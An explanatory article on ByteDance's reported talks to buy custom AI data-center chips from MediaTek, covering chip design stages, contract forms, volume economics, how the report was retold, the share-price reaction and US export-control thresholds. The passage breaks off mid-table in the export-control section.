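# ByteDance's reported deal to buy custom AI chips from MediaTek

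## How a company buys a custom AI chip

A custom AI chip is a processor that a chip company designs for one customer's data centers. Several of the largest internet companies use such chips alongside Nvidia's standard models. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was in advanced talks to buy custom chips from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, according to TechNode's *ByteDance nears deal to buy MediaTek’s custom AI chips for data centers* (2026). Such a purchase usually starts long before the chip exists, so the contract has to settle who pays for the design, who orders the manufacturing and who loses money if the chip fails or comes late.

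### The two companies

ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising on its short-video apps, TikTok abroad and Douyin in China. It also runs the chatbot Doubao, and The Information reported that in February 2026 it released a video-generating model, Seedance 2.0, to consumers and businesses in China. Every recommended video, chatbot answer and generated clip uses computing time in a data center. ByteDance was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion for 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to *消息称字节跳动洽谈采购联发科 AI 芯片用于数据中心* (杨, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the Bloomberg report.

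MediaTek designs chips and leaves manufacturing to foundries, companies such as TSMC and Samsung that make chips to other firms' designs. Its main product is the smartphone system-on-chip, a single piece of silicon that holds the processor cores, graphics and memory controllers. *MediaTek expands from smartphones into AI infrastructure* (Peddie and Maher, 2026) reports that MediaTek's 2025 revenue was $19.1 billion and that the company says it has led the world in smartphone-chip shipments since the third quarter of 2020. Its business in AI chips for data centers is far smaller, and the company expects about $2 billion from it in 2026.

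A phone chip and a data-center chip do different work, but much of the engineering is the same. Both contain billions of transistors made with a foundry's newest manufacturing process, and both have a power limit, set by the battery in a phone and by electricity and cooling in a data center. Phones have little use for very fast links between chips, so MediaTek had to build new technology for these. It was already selling such links to data-center customers in November 2019, when it announced one that carries 112 gigabits per second (MediaTek, 2019). MediaTek's *From Silicon to Scale* dates the start of the whole effort to more than a decade ago, though this is the seller's own account. MediaTek also has a short record with complete AI chips. Peddie and Maher report that its first one for a data center was to enter production only in the fourth quarter of 2026.

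### Standard and custom accelerators

A computer stores an AI model as a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and runs the model by multiplying and adding with them over and over. An AI accelerator is a chip that does this arithmetic quickly. Nvidia's accelerators are off-the-shelf products, which means it sells the same chip design to many customers. Such a chip has to run thousands of different programs, so it includes circuits that any one buyer may hardly use.

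A custom accelerator, or ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), is designed for one customer. Google's TPU is the best-known example. Designers can leave out what the customer doesn't need and use the space and power for what the customer runs most. But the customer has to write or commission much of the software, while Nvidia's chips come with mature programming tools. A design that suits today's models may also work poorly for those of three years from now.

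Inference is an easier target for a custom chip than training, although some custom chips train models too. In training, thousands of accelerators work together for weeks to adjust a model's weights, and researchers keep changing the method. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. The calculation stays much the same from one request to the next and repeats billions of times, so even a small saving per answer adds up.

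Inference is also why discussions of these chips focus so much on memory. Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes. In the simplest design, the chip reads all of them to produce each new word. If the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, one pass takes 25 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 40 words per second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. (Operators serve many users at once so that they can share each pass.) Large accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips vertically right beside the processor and connects them to it with thousands of short links.

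### From specification to volume production

The durations below are rough figures for a large accelerator on an advanced process. The stages overlap, and projects vary a good deal.

The customer and its design partner first write a specification, which takes perhaps three to six months. It sets out which models the chip should run and how fast, along with its power use, memory and target cost. The customer normally leads this step because it knows its own software best, while the partner advises on what the foundry can make.

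Logic design comes next. Engineers write code that describes what every part of the chip does at each tick of its clock, and other engineers simulate that code to find errors. The simulation often takes more people than writing the code. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Logic design commonly takes nine to eighteen months, and a customer with its own chip team may do all of it. ByteDance has been building such a team. In June 2024 it was advertising for 15 ASIC designers, according to a Reuters story in Fast Company Middle East, *TikTok owner ByteDance and Broadcom are developing an advanced AI chip*.

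Customers license some of the hardest circuit blocks from a supplier that has already made them work in silicon, because they would gain nothing by redesigning them. The standard example is a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which combines many parallel streams of data into one very fast stream, sends it over a few wires to another chip and separates it again at the far end. MediaTek offers SerDes blocks of up to 224 gigabits per second, along with interfaces to HBM and links between pieces of silicon in the same package. The supplier may charge a licence fee, a royalty on each chip, or both.

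In physical design, engineers turn the netlist into a layout of the shapes that will be made on the silicon. They place the gates, route the wires between them, distribute the clock signal, and check that every signal arrives in time and that the chip won't overheat. This takes another six to twelve months, partly overlapping with the logic design. It requires detailed knowledge of a specific foundry's rules, so even customers with their own designers often hand it to a partner.

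Customers can also hand over the work at other points. Global Unichip Corp. (GUC) is a Taiwanese design-service company whose only foundry is TSMC, according to TSMC's *Global UniChip Corp*. A GUC brochure says a customer can come with a specification, a netlist, a finished layout, or the masks for manufacture. A customer with only a specification leaves nearly all the engineering to GUC, while one with a layout mostly needs help with production.

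Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry. The foundry makes a set of photomasks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip, and starts processing wafers. For an advanced chip, the masks alone can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the first wafers take three to five months. A serious error found after tape-out may require new masks and another production run, so design teams delay tape-out if they are unsure of the design. Reuters reported that the design of ByteDance's chip with Broadcom was well under way in June 2024, but tape-out had not begun, and TSMC was not expected to start manufacturing that year.

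The foundry or a specialist packaging firm cuts the wafers into individual chips, called dies, and joins one or more dies to the HBM stacks, which come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Ordinary circuit-board wiring is too coarse for the thousands of connections needed, so this step uses advanced packaging, a group of methods for joining several dies and memory stacks in one dense unit. TSMC's CoWoS typically sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer that carries fine wiring, while Intel's EMIB embeds small silicon bridges in the base only where two parts meet.

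Engineers from both companies power up the first packaged samples, measure speed and heat, and run the customer's real software. Testing commonly takes three to nine months, or longer if the design needs a correction. It makes sense to order in volume only after testing, although a customer in a hurry may take the risk of booking wafers earlier. ByteDance seems to have planned something close to this early ordering for an inference chip it wanted Samsung to make. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance turns to Samsung for custom AI chip production*, ByteDance expected samples by the end of March 2026 and at least 100,000 chips in the same year. If manufacture and packaging take about five months, that leaves about four months for tests.

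A company can reasonably expect a custom chip to take two to three years from specification to volume production, or less if the partner can reuse an earlier design. Companies that want new chips more often have to run projects in parallel. MediaTek expects to mass-produce a second-generation chip for its main customer in the first quarter of 2028, according to *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026). That is about fifteen months after its first data-center AI chip was due to enter production, which is too little time to develop a chip from scratch.

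A shortage of manufacturing capacity can delay even a well-designed chip. TrendForce (2026), drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, describes bottlenecks from wafer fabrication to advanced packaging. Memory is also scarce, and The Decoder reports that ByteDance's talks with Samsung covered memory supplies as well as manufacturing. A partner that has already reserved capacity with these suppliers may be more valuable to a customer than one that is slightly better at circuit design.

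### Who pays, and who carries the risk

The bill has two parts. The one-time part, which the industry calls non-recurring engineering or NRE, covers design work, licences, masks and tests. The other is the price of each chip. Contracts differ in how they divide the two, and the three basic forms look roughly like this:

| Contract | What the partner does | One-time fee | Price per chip | Main risks |
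|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design service only | Designs all or part of the chip and hands over the layout | Customer pays, usually in instalments as the work advances | Lowest: customer pays foundry, packaging plant and memory maker directly | Customer carries poor yield, shortages and weak demand |
| Back-end design with turnkey service | Turns the customer's logic into a layout, then orders wafers, packaging and parts and delivers finished chips | Customer pays most or all of it | Manufacturing cost plus the partner's margin | Partner carries much of the production risk; customer answers for errors in its own logic and for the volume it ordered |
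| Purchase of a finished chip | Designs the whole chip, has it made and sells it | Small or none: seller recovers the cost through sales | Highest | Seller carries the design risk; customer depends on one seller and may have to commit to a volume |

Real contracts mix these forms. A turnkey partner may cut its engineering fee for a customer that promises a large order, and a seller of finished chips may ask for a deposit. The wording also determines who bears the risk of a low yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). A customer that buys wafers pays for the faulty chips too, while one that buys working chips at a fixed price leaves that risk to the partner, which will have charged for it.

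Suppose a chip costs $200 million to develop and the customer expects to buy 200,000 of them. A seller that finances the development itself has to add $1,000 to the price of each chip to recover its money. If the customer then buys only 100,000, the seller is $100 million short. Sellers therefore ask for minimum orders and advance payments, which protect them if the customer's forecast is too high.

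A partner that both designs and delivers the chips soon earns more from selling them than from engineering. In December 2025, turnkey business made up 74% of GUC's sales and engineering fees 25%. That is one month at one company, but it suggests why a design house might accept a low engineering fee to win a project that will ship in large numbers.

ByteDance's reported agreement with the US chipmaker Qualcomm seems to combine two of these arrangements. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Qualcomm would supply millions of ASICs and, according to a separate source, would also help ByteDance take a chip design it had already finished through production. MediaTek also offers at least two routes, according to Peddie and Maher. In one, customers develop specialized processors that plug into Nvidia's server racks through Nvidia's links. In the other, MediaTek takes responsibility for the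 complete accelerator, from the computing circuits to the first working silicon. 杨 mentions only an undetermined number of custom chips for ByteDance, which would fit either a turnkey contract or the purchase of a finished chip. ByteDance's costs if the project failed would be quite different under the two.

### Why volume decides

All the numbers in this example are invented. An off-the-shelf accelerator costs $10,000. A custom chip that does the same work costs $6,000 to make and deliver, but first the buyer has to pay the $200 million for development and another $100 million for its own engineers and software. The custom chip saves $4,000 each time it replaces a standard one, so the buyer gets its money back after

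$300 million ÷ $4,000 = 75,000 chips.

A company that needs 10,000 chips would spend $360 million on custom chips, or $36,000 each, compared with $100 million for the standard product. For 500,000 chips, it would spend $3.3 billion on custom chips compared with $5 billion on standard ones, and the one-time cost would fall to $600 per chip.

The break-even point moves easily. If an error after tape-out adds $40 million, it rises to 85,000 custom chips. If the custom chip does only 80% of the standard chip's work, the buyer needs five to replace four, and the break-even point rises to 150,000. It also rises to 150,000 if the standard chip's seller responds by cutting its price to $8,000. Someone planning a custom chip has to guess prices and workloads two or three years ahead.

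ByteDance's reported orders are at least 100,000 chips in one case and millions in another. Those volumes are large enough for this arithmetic to work, though ByteDance's actual fees and prices are not public. The comparison with a standard chip also holds only if the buyer can get one. US export limits prevent ByteDance from buying Nvidia's best accelerators, and 杨 adds that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei struggle to meet all of its demand. A custom chip may therefore be worth buying for a company in this position, even if it looks too expensive compared with Nvidia's chips.

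## The October 2026 report

On Thursday, 15 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that ByteDance was close to an agreement with MediaTek for data-center chips, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg apparently described the deal as still under negotiation from the start, because the address of its page, which TechNode links to, contains the words "bytedance in talks to secure mediatek ai chips".

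According to 杨's retelling, ByteDance and MediaTek were in advanced talks about custom chips to run ByteDance's data centers, with the number of ASICs MediaTek would supply still undecided. If the deal went through, ByteDance might become the second-largest customer of MediaTek's custom-chip business, after Google's parent, Alphabet. TechNode adds that the agreement was not yet final.

All of these details come from Bloomberg's unnamed sources. Readers can't tell how many there were, or whether they worked for ByteDance, MediaTek or a third company such as a supplier or a bank. People close to a negotiation can gain from publicity. News of a big customer makes MediaTek look like a serious competitor to Qualcomm and Broadcom, and a buyer can use one supplier's offer to get a better price from another. Nothing suggests that either motive applied here, but the possibility is a good reason to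 want a second source.

*ByteDance nears chip supply deal with MediaTek for data centres* (Manoj, 2026), a Reuters item, is two sentences long. In the second, Reuters says it could not immediately verify the report. News agencies use this phrase when they pass on another outlet's exclusive before their own reporters have confirmed it. The item therefore adds no evidence of its own, but the caveat doesn't mean that Reuters doubted the story.

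Bloomberg's wording suggests that its sources did not know of a signed contract between ByteDance and MediaTek. Its October report described only talks. In May 2026, also citing people familiar with the matter, Bloomberg had reported that Qualcomm "reached a deal" to supply ByteDance, as Reuters relayed at the time.

### Motives and the "second-largest customer"

Much of 杨's account explains why the two companies would want a deal. ByteDance can't buy the best foreign accelerators and is spending heavily on data centers, as Bloomberg had already reported from unnamed sources in *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). MediaTek wants to depend less on phones and is aiming for 15% of an $80 billion data-center chip market in 2027. That would be $12 billion, six times what it expects from AI chips in 2026. Nvidia announced in September that it would invest $3.5 billion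 in MediaTek, which should help.

These motives make a deal plausible, but they are poor evidence that one is close, because both companies would have the same motives if the talks had stalled. A deal with ByteDance would also contribute little to the 2027 target unless much of the chip already exists, because a design started from a specification in late 2026 would earn MediaTek at most engineering fees in 2027.

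ByteDance's ranking as the second-largest customer can only be an estimate, because the size of its order was undecided. Ranking second may also not require a very large order, since MediaTek's data-center business is too young to have many large customers.

ByteDance would not necessarily be the second customer to sign, either. Some months before the Bloomberg story, the trade publication DIGITIMES reported that MediaTek was set to win a second large custom-chip customer besides Google, and that people in the industry expected it to be Meta, according to 赵 in *报道：联发科ASIC拿下谷歌以外“第二大客户”，预计为Meta*. That report also relied on unnamed people, so it doesn't establish who came second, but a later mention of MediaTek's "second customer" could refer to a company other than ByteDance.

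### What the story leaves out

Neither 杨, TechNode nor Manoj gives a price, a chip specification, a foundry, a delivery date or a location for the data centers. Retellings usually keep such details, so Bloomberg probably didn't have them.

Outsiders can't estimate the deal's value, even roughly, without a price and a quantity. The number of chips was reportedly undecided, and the price may well have been too, since it depends on the volume. Hypothetically, 100,000 chips at $5,000 each would cost $500 million, while a million chips at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion.

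Because the specification is missing, it is unclear whether ByteDance wants the chip for training or inference, and who would design its computing circuits. 杨 notes that US rules allow a Chinese company to work with a chip designer in this way as long as the computing power it buys stays below certain thresholds. Without knowing how powerful the chip is, nobody outside the talks can check whether it is below those thresholds.

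The choice of foundry would affect both the schedule and the risk. A new design begun in late 2026 would normally reach volume production between late 2028 and late 2029. The chips could arrive sooner if ByteDance's own engineers had largely finished the design before bringing it to MediaTek. The data centers could be in China or abroad, since ByteDance serves users in both places.

None of the three accounts carries a comment from ByteDance or MediaTek.

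### How the story changed in retelling

Some outlets stayed close to Bloomberg's wording, as in the headline of Sunil (2026), *TikTok owner ByteDance in advanced talks to buy custom AI chips*. Others made slightly stronger claims. In Korea, 황 (2026), in *[글로벌 특징주] 바이트댄스, 미디어텍과 데이터센터 반도체 공급 계약 임박*, described ByteDance as on the verge of signing, whereas parties in advanced talks may still disagree about important terms. According to a note at the top, the Korean article began as an AI translation of the Bloomberg story, and a journalist then checked it.

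The quantity also differs between reports. 杨 writes that it is still to be decided, while TechNode describes it as undisclosed, which could mean that the companies had agreed on a number but not published it. The Chinese financial site CFi.CN, in *字节跳动接近敲定联发科AI数据中心芯片大单* (2026), reports that MediaTek would supply "a certain number" of chips but calls the deal a "big order" in its headline. It also reports that ByteDance will become MediaTek's second important custom-chip customer if the deal goes through, whereas 杨 writes only that it might become the second-largest.

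The biggest changes to the report came in Taiwan the next day. The headline of 卓 (2026), *焦點股》聯發科：接獲字節跳動ASIC大單！股價終止連7跌*, presents the deal as done, stating that MediaTek has received a big ASIC order from ByteDance. The article's first sentence describes the order only as a rumour, then cites foreign media for the claim that the two companies are close to an agreement.

卓 also reports, citing foreign media, that the cooperation is to cover chip design and turnkey service. Neither 杨 nor TechNode mentions this in their accounts of Bloomberg's story. It may come from 卓's other source, a new note by a US broker, which also includes a development timetable and a revenue forecast of $20–25 billion for 2029. The forecast assumes sales of a million chips a year, although Bloomberg's sources had given no number.

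By early that afternoon, the news and the forecast had become mixed. In *台積2奈米需求強勁 聯發科拚字節跳動大單挹注*, 蘇 (2026) summarises an analyst's views on several Taiwanese companies. 蘇 first writes that MediaTek is reportedly close to an agreement with ByteDance, but later that ByteDance "has now reached" one. 蘇 also writes that the two companies will start joint development in the first half of 2027, whereas in 卓's article the broker expects that it may start then.

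The firmer wording doesn't seem to be based on any new fact. 蘇 cites no document, company statement or additional source for the claim that the agreement exists, and the article's opening contradicts it. Most likely, a condition was lost when the analyst's notes were shortened. The Taiwanese articles therefore shouldn't count as confirmation of Bloomberg's report, however many there are.

### MediaTek's share price

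MediaTek's shares fell for seven trading days in a row through 15 October, then rose on the morning of 16 October, which might suggest that investors believed the report. At 9:51 the shares stood at NT$4,300, up 3.24%, according to 卓. 杨 puts the company's market value at about $210 billion, so the rise was worth roughly $7 billion.

The timing makes it less likely that the ByteDance story caused that rise. A radio station in Texas had posted Manoj's item by 10:03 a.m. Taipei time on 15 October. The Taiwanese market had more than three hours left to trade, yet MediaTek still closed lower that day. The news may have reduced the loss, but it didn't reverse it. By comparison, Qualcomm's shares rose nearly 5% on the day of Bloomberg's May report about the company's deal with ByteDance.

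The whole Taiwanese market was also recovering the next morning. Newtalk, the site that published 蘇's article, reported a rebound of more than 440 points at the opening, a little under 1% on an index that had dipped below 48,000 the day before. TSMC had just published third-quarter results above its forecast. MediaTek rose by more than the market, so there was probably a reason specific to the company. It could have been Bloomberg's story, the broker's much more specific forecast, or buyers who thought the shares had become cheap.

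MediaTek's shares had become cheaper. On 6 October they fell NT$245 to close at NT$4,920, the same reporter wrote in *聯發科回檔跌主因* (蘇, 2026). The fall came during a row over cuts to the AI tools available to the company's engineers, in which one well-known stock analyst threatened to sell all his MediaTek shares. On 12 October the shares fell together with TSMC and the wider market, according to 自由時報's *4萬9失守！台積電、聯發科重挫 指數跌逾500點* (2026). These figures imply a close of NT$5,165 on 5 October and about NT$4,165 on 15 October, a loss of about NT$1,000. The shares regained NT$135 of that on the morning of the 16th.

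The rise in MediaTek's shares didn't last. On 30 October they fell below NT$4,000 during trading, their lowest in nearly two months. 三立新聞網's *魏哲家曾盼台積電追上「它」！聯發科法說當日重挫 網笑CC金口成真* (2026) attributes the drop to a sharp fall in US shares and to worries about yields in advanced packaging, neither of which has much to do with whether ByteDance signs.

Even a jump in the share price with no other apparent cause would have been limited evidence. Most investors had read the same reports as everyone else, so the price could at best reflect how much they trusted Bloomberg and how valuable they thought the contract would be.

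### Status in early December 2026

News searches from mid-October to early December 2026 found no reports of a signing, a denial or a collapse in the talks. The closest thing to an update from either company was MediaTek's quarterly investor conference on 30 October. An investment executive quoted in 三立新聞網's *聯發科重挫跌近3成能撿便宜* (2026) said the good news from the conference included a new customer and a higher forecast for AI-chip revenue.

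More recently, Peddie (2026), in *MediaTek's AI bets diverge across markets*, described the company's cloud ASIC business as growing while its plans for cars stall. A chip still under negotiation in October would hardly bring in much revenue by December, so growth in late 2026 must come mainly from other customers and is not evidence of a ByteDance contract.

The lack of an announcement is only slight evidence against a deal. ByteDance is private and has no stock-market investors to inform. MediaTek is listed and has to disclose important events, but chip designers often discuss a project without naming the customer, and a contract may require them to keep the name secret. The companies could have signed without saying so, or they could still be negotiating, since seven weeks is not long to settle volumes, engineering fees and compliance with US export rules.

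## What MediaTek and analysts said afterwards

Two weeks after Bloomberg's report, MediaTek told its quarterly investor conference on 30 October 2026 that it had a second customer for custom AI accelerators. It expects the first revenue from this customer in 2028. According to TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026), the company did not disclose the customer's identity, the contract's value or the number of chips it will ship. Liu reports that the chief executive, Rick Tsai, and the chief financial officer, David Ku, addressed rumours about the customer's identity during the call.

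MediaTek's silence is normal for the company and doesn't suggest that the customer is Chinese or politically sensitive. Presenting its first-quarter 2026 results, MediaTek described even its first accelerator customer only as "a US hyperscale customer" (an American company with very large data centers). The press identifies that customer as Google.

The second customer is also easy to confuse with MediaTek's second accelerator project, a new generation of chip for the main customer that is due to enter volume production in the first quarter of 2028. When MediaTek presented its results for the last quarter of 2025, long before the ByteDance story, it mentioned a follow-on project with revenue from 2028. That project was most likely the new chip for the main customer, so the shared date of 2028 doesn't link it to ByteDance.

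Tsai expects about $16 billion from the first programme alone in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). That would be 20% of the market as MediaTek measures it, the top of the target range it set in July. MediaTek therefore doesn't need ByteDance, or any other new customer, to reach its 2027 target.

### The broker's schedule

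The most detailed forecast of a ByteDance chip is in the US broker's note that 卓 reported on 16 October without naming the broker. The broker thinks the two companies may start jointly developing an inference chip in the first half of 2027. It expects the chip to tape out in the first half of 2028 and volume production to bring in revenue from early 2029.

蘇 gives the same dates and revenue estimate, but attributes the views to a Taiwanese analyst, 紀緯明. The two articles should count as one estimate. They appeared a few hours apart and agree on every figure they share, so both are probably based on the broker's note.

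The schedule is fast, with about a year between the start of joint work and tape-out, when logic design alone commonly takes nine to eighteen months. A year could be enough if ByteDance's engineers bring a finished or nearly finished logic design. This would fit 蘇's description of MediaTek's role as back-end design with turnkey service. 卓's less specific wording leaves open who would design the logic.

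The schedule after tape-out is also tight. If first wafers and testing take the usual time and the volume order takes about five months to make, finished chips arrive 11 to 19 months after tape-out. A design sent to the foundry in January 2028 would reach customers in volume between December 2028 and August 2029, and one sent in June 2028 would do so between May 2029 and January 2030. Volume revenue in early 2029 therefore requires an early tape-out and a first version without serious errors, or a customer willing to order wafers before testing is finished.

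### A million chips a year

The broker's revenue estimate for 2029 is the product of two assumptions. It assumes that ByteDance needs a million chips a year and pays an average of $20,000 to $25,000 for each:

1,000,000 × $20,000 = $20 billion

1,000,000 × $25,000 = $25 billion

The table repeats the calculation for 100,000 and 350,000 chips, two volumes that come from reports about ByteDance's planned chip with Samsung.

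| Chips per year | Revenue at $20,000 each | Revenue at $25,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 350,000 | $7 billion | $8.75 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $20 billion | $25 billion |

The revenue estimate depends far more on volume than on price. Moving from the lowest volume to the highest raises revenue tenfold, while moving from the bottom to the top of the broker's price range raises it by a quarter. 卓 does not explain why the broker chose a volume of one million.

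At a million chips, this project would bring in more than MediaTek's entire 2025 revenue of $19.1 billion. In its first year of volume production, it would also bring in more than Tsai expects from the main customer's programme in 2027. ByteDance would be spending 29% to 36% of $70 billion, the maximum capital budget it was reportedly considering for 2026, which also has to cover buildings, power equipment, networks and other suppliers' chips. Its budget may well be larger by 2029, but ByteDance also reportedly has an agreement with Qualcomm for millions of custom chips, so its demand would have to be large enough for both suppliers.

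At 100,000 chips, the project would earn MediaTek about as much in a year as the company expects from its first accelerator in the fourth quarter of 2026 alone. The contract would still be useful but would hardly change the company's prospects.

Analysts expected MediaTek's revenue from custom AI chips to grow very fast even before the Bloomberg story. In August, S&P Global (2026) published their average forecasts of NT$535 billion (about $17 billion) for 2027 and NT$1.4 trillion (about $44 billion) for 2028, converted here at MediaTek's October exchange rate of NT$31.7 to the dollar. Revenue from a million ByteDance chips would equal roughly half of the 2028 forecast, and revenue from 100,000 would equal about 5%. Some analysts may already have included a second customer in August, because the trade press had been writing about one since early July. Adding the broker's estimate to their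 forecasts could therefore count the same revenue twice.

### Revenue and profit from bought-in parts

The broker expects each ByteDance chip to bring MediaTek more revenue than each Google TPU does, because ByteDance may want MediaTek to buy parts as well as arrange manufacture and packaging. 卓 gives HBM and substrates as examples of such parts. A substrate is the base that carries the dies and memory stacks and connects them to the circuit board.

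These parts are expensive, but MediaTek doesn't make them and can add only a modest margin. ByteDance could approach the same three HBM makers itself, so it would know roughly what the memory costs. In this example with invented numbers, MediaTek earns $4,000 on the chip itself and adds 5% to $10,000 worth of memory and substrates.

| Per chip | ByteDance buys the parts | MediaTek buys the parts |
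|---|---|---|
| Price MediaTek charges | $10,000 | $20,500 |
| MediaTek's costs | $6,000 | $16,000 |
| Gross profit | $4,000 | $4,500 |
| Gross margin | 40% | 22% |

For a million chips, buying the parts would more than double MediaTek's revenue, adding $10.5 billion, but would raise its gross profit by only an eighth, or $0.5 billion. The broker's $20–25 billion figure may therefore overstate the contract's value to MediaTek's shareholders.

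Under international accounting rules, a company normally reports the full price of parts as revenue if it controls them before passing them on, but only its commission if it just arranges the purchase. Two contracts with the same chips and the same profit could therefore differ by billions of dollars in reported revenue.

Memory prices would have a similar effect. If the memory for each chip cost $3,000 more in 2029 than the broker assumes, and MediaTek passed the increase on, a million chips would bring in another $3 billion in revenue without any extra work by MediaTek.

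MediaTek's forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 gives some support to the broker's comparison with Google. *MediaTek raises ASIC outlook as fourth-quarter revenue could jump 32%* (Liu, 2026) attributes the expected growth to faster shipments of AI accelerators. These would bring in $2.5 billion, well over a third of the company's revenue. Yet MediaTek expects its gross margin to fall only slightly, from 46.3% to about 45%. If its other products keep their third-quarter margin, the accelerators' margin works out at about 43%, or between 39% and 47% across the company's forecast range. The margin would probably be lower if resold memory made up most of the chip's price. So Google may well buy its own memory, although the margins on MediaTek's other products could also change during the quarter.

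Buying parts for a customer also ties up money. If MediaTek spent $10 billion a year on memory and substrates and had to pay its suppliers three months before ByteDance paid for the chips, it would have $2.5 billion tied up at any time. MediaTek has been raising money for such needs. TelecomLead reports a $3.9 billion convertible bond, with Nvidia and Alphabet among the buyers, which should help the company secure manufacturing capacity and components. In early December Peddie wrote that a syndicated loan, newly reported by Bloomberg, would provide working capital for the growth in custom chips. MediaTek needs this money for the Google programme anyway, so neither the bond nor the loan is evidence of a contract with ByteDance.

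### Is the second customer ByteDance?

The timing is the best argument that ByteDance is the customer. On 15 October Bloomberg's sources said talks were at an advanced stage, and 15 days later MediaTek said it had secured a customer. The companies could have signed in between, even with the number of chips undecided, because a development contract can leave the volume for later.

The revenue dates match less closely. MediaTek expects the first revenue from its second customer in 2028, while the broker expects volume revenue from ByteDance in early 2029. The gap could be as long as a year, or only a few weeks if MediaTek meant the end of 2028.

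Engineering fees might close the gap, because a customer usually pays them long before it receives finished chips. If MediaTek reported ByteDance's fee as revenue at tape-out, the revenue would come in the first half of 2028, in line with both forecasts. If it reported the fee gradually as the work advanced, the first revenue would come in 2027, but MediaTek might not have mentioned such a small sum. A fee of $200 million, for example, would be just over 1% of the $16 billion it expects from its first programme in 2027.

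The mismatch is therefore only weak evidence against ByteDance. The 2029 date is also one broker's estimate, which could easily be off by a year for a project that, as far as outsiders knew, had no contract yet.

TechSpot had earlier reported, citing industry sources, that MediaTek was trying to win Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, as a customer for custom chips. At that time MediaTek expected about $1 billion from AI chips in 2026. It had doubled that forecast by the time it presented its first-quarter results, so its contacts with Meta probably go back to the spring of 2026 or earlier.

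DIGITIMES's *無懼高通！ 聯發科左手猛攻TPU、右手開拓ASIC「第二家客戶」* (2026), the trade-press story about a second customer, appeared in early July. According to 赵's retelling, supply-chain sources said MediaTek was working with Meta, mainly on AI accelerators. Meta's agreements with Broadcom, Arm and Qualcomm had not interrupted this work. The same article counts ByteDance among Qualcomm's customers and doesn't connect it with MediaTek.

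Later that month, Liu (2026) reported in *Meta, MediaTek, TSMC push AI chips to challenge Google* that industry sources saw MediaTek as a clear partner for Meta among Taiwanese chip designers. The sources also expected Qualcomm and Broadcom to remain important partners.

A chip for Meta would fit MediaTek's 2028 date. If the two companies were working on an accelerator by the spring or summer of 2026, a normal development time of two to three years would put it in volume production between the spring of 2028 and the summer of 2029. A ByteDance chip started in 2027 would have to be developed much faster to earn anything from sales in 2028.

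But there are fewer independent reports about Meta than it seems. Liu writes for DIGITIMES and 赵 was retelling a DIGITIMES story, so most of the evidence comes from one publication and its unnamed contacts. The wording also became firmer in the retelling, as it later did with ByteDance. DIGITIMES's headline describes MediaTek as opening up a second customer, while 赵's describes it as winning one. Later in the article, 赵 still writes about what would happen *if* MediaTek finally secured Meta. Industry observers quoted in the article also point out that Meta has changed its plans for its own chips several times.

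Bloomberg's story is also weak evidence against Meta being a customer. ByteDance would be unlikely to rank second, behind Alphabet, if Meta had already placed a very large order. But Meta could have ordered a modest number of chips, or Bloomberg's sources may not have known about its project.

The only evidence for a third candidate, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a comparison. 卓 reports the broker's view that ByteDance's cooperation with MediaTek would resemble xAI's, in which MediaTek apparently also helps to buy parts. The article gives no chip, date or volume for xAI, and no details of how far that cooperation has progressed. It also calls ByteDance MediaTek's second large cloud customer after Google, which would exclude xAI. Perhaps the broker doesn't count xAI as a cloud provider, or xAI had not yet committed to an order.

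Meta is the somewhat better guess on this evidence, mainly because reports of its work with MediaTek came earlier and the dates fit. This is far from proof, and the customer could also be a company no one has mentioned. In early December, Google was still the only customer Peddie named for MediaTek's custom accelerators.

MediaTek could rule out many candidates by naming the customer's country, as it did for its first customer. Knowing whether the 2028 revenue comes from engineering fees or chip sales would also help. TelecomLead also reports that MediaTek is pursuing more business with cloud providers and AI companies. ByteDance may be one of these prospects, in which case investors learned nothing on 30 October about how its talks were going.

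## US export limits on a custom chip for ByteDance

A chip that MediaTek designs in Taiwan for ByteDance needs a US export licence if it exceeds the US government's per-chip performance limits. The rules for AI chips don't cap how many chips below those limits ByteDance may buy. A separate rule for foundries is probably the harder obstacle. It requires them to treat almost any large modern chip as too powerful unless its designer has a special status with the US government.

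### Why US law applies to a Taiwanese chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS also controls some goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

US export limits apply to a foreign-made AI chip only if it meets two conditions. The chip must match an entry on the US control list, chiefly entry 3A090. It must also be a direct product of certain American software or technology, or come from a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip meets the second condition, because designers use software from Synopsys and Cadence, and TSMC and Samsung run machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. Whether the limits apply to MediaTek's chip therefore depends on whether it matches the control list entry.

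BIS revised its chip rules on 19 November 2026 but kept this rule's worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A listed chip stays under US law wherever it goes, although many shipments need no licence. MediaTek could send one from Taiwan to a Google data center in Finland without a licence but would need a licence to send it to ByteDance in China.

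### The thresholds in entry 3A090

The present form of the entry dates from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced an older version with two simpler paragraphs, .a for the strongest chips and .b for somewhat weaker ones. Both use the same two measures:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

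Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

TPP stands for total processing performance. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The applicable area includes only dies with the three-dimensional transistors that foundries introduced at around the 16-nanometre generation, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheap, old-fashioned silicon. The limits for data-center chips are:

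| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
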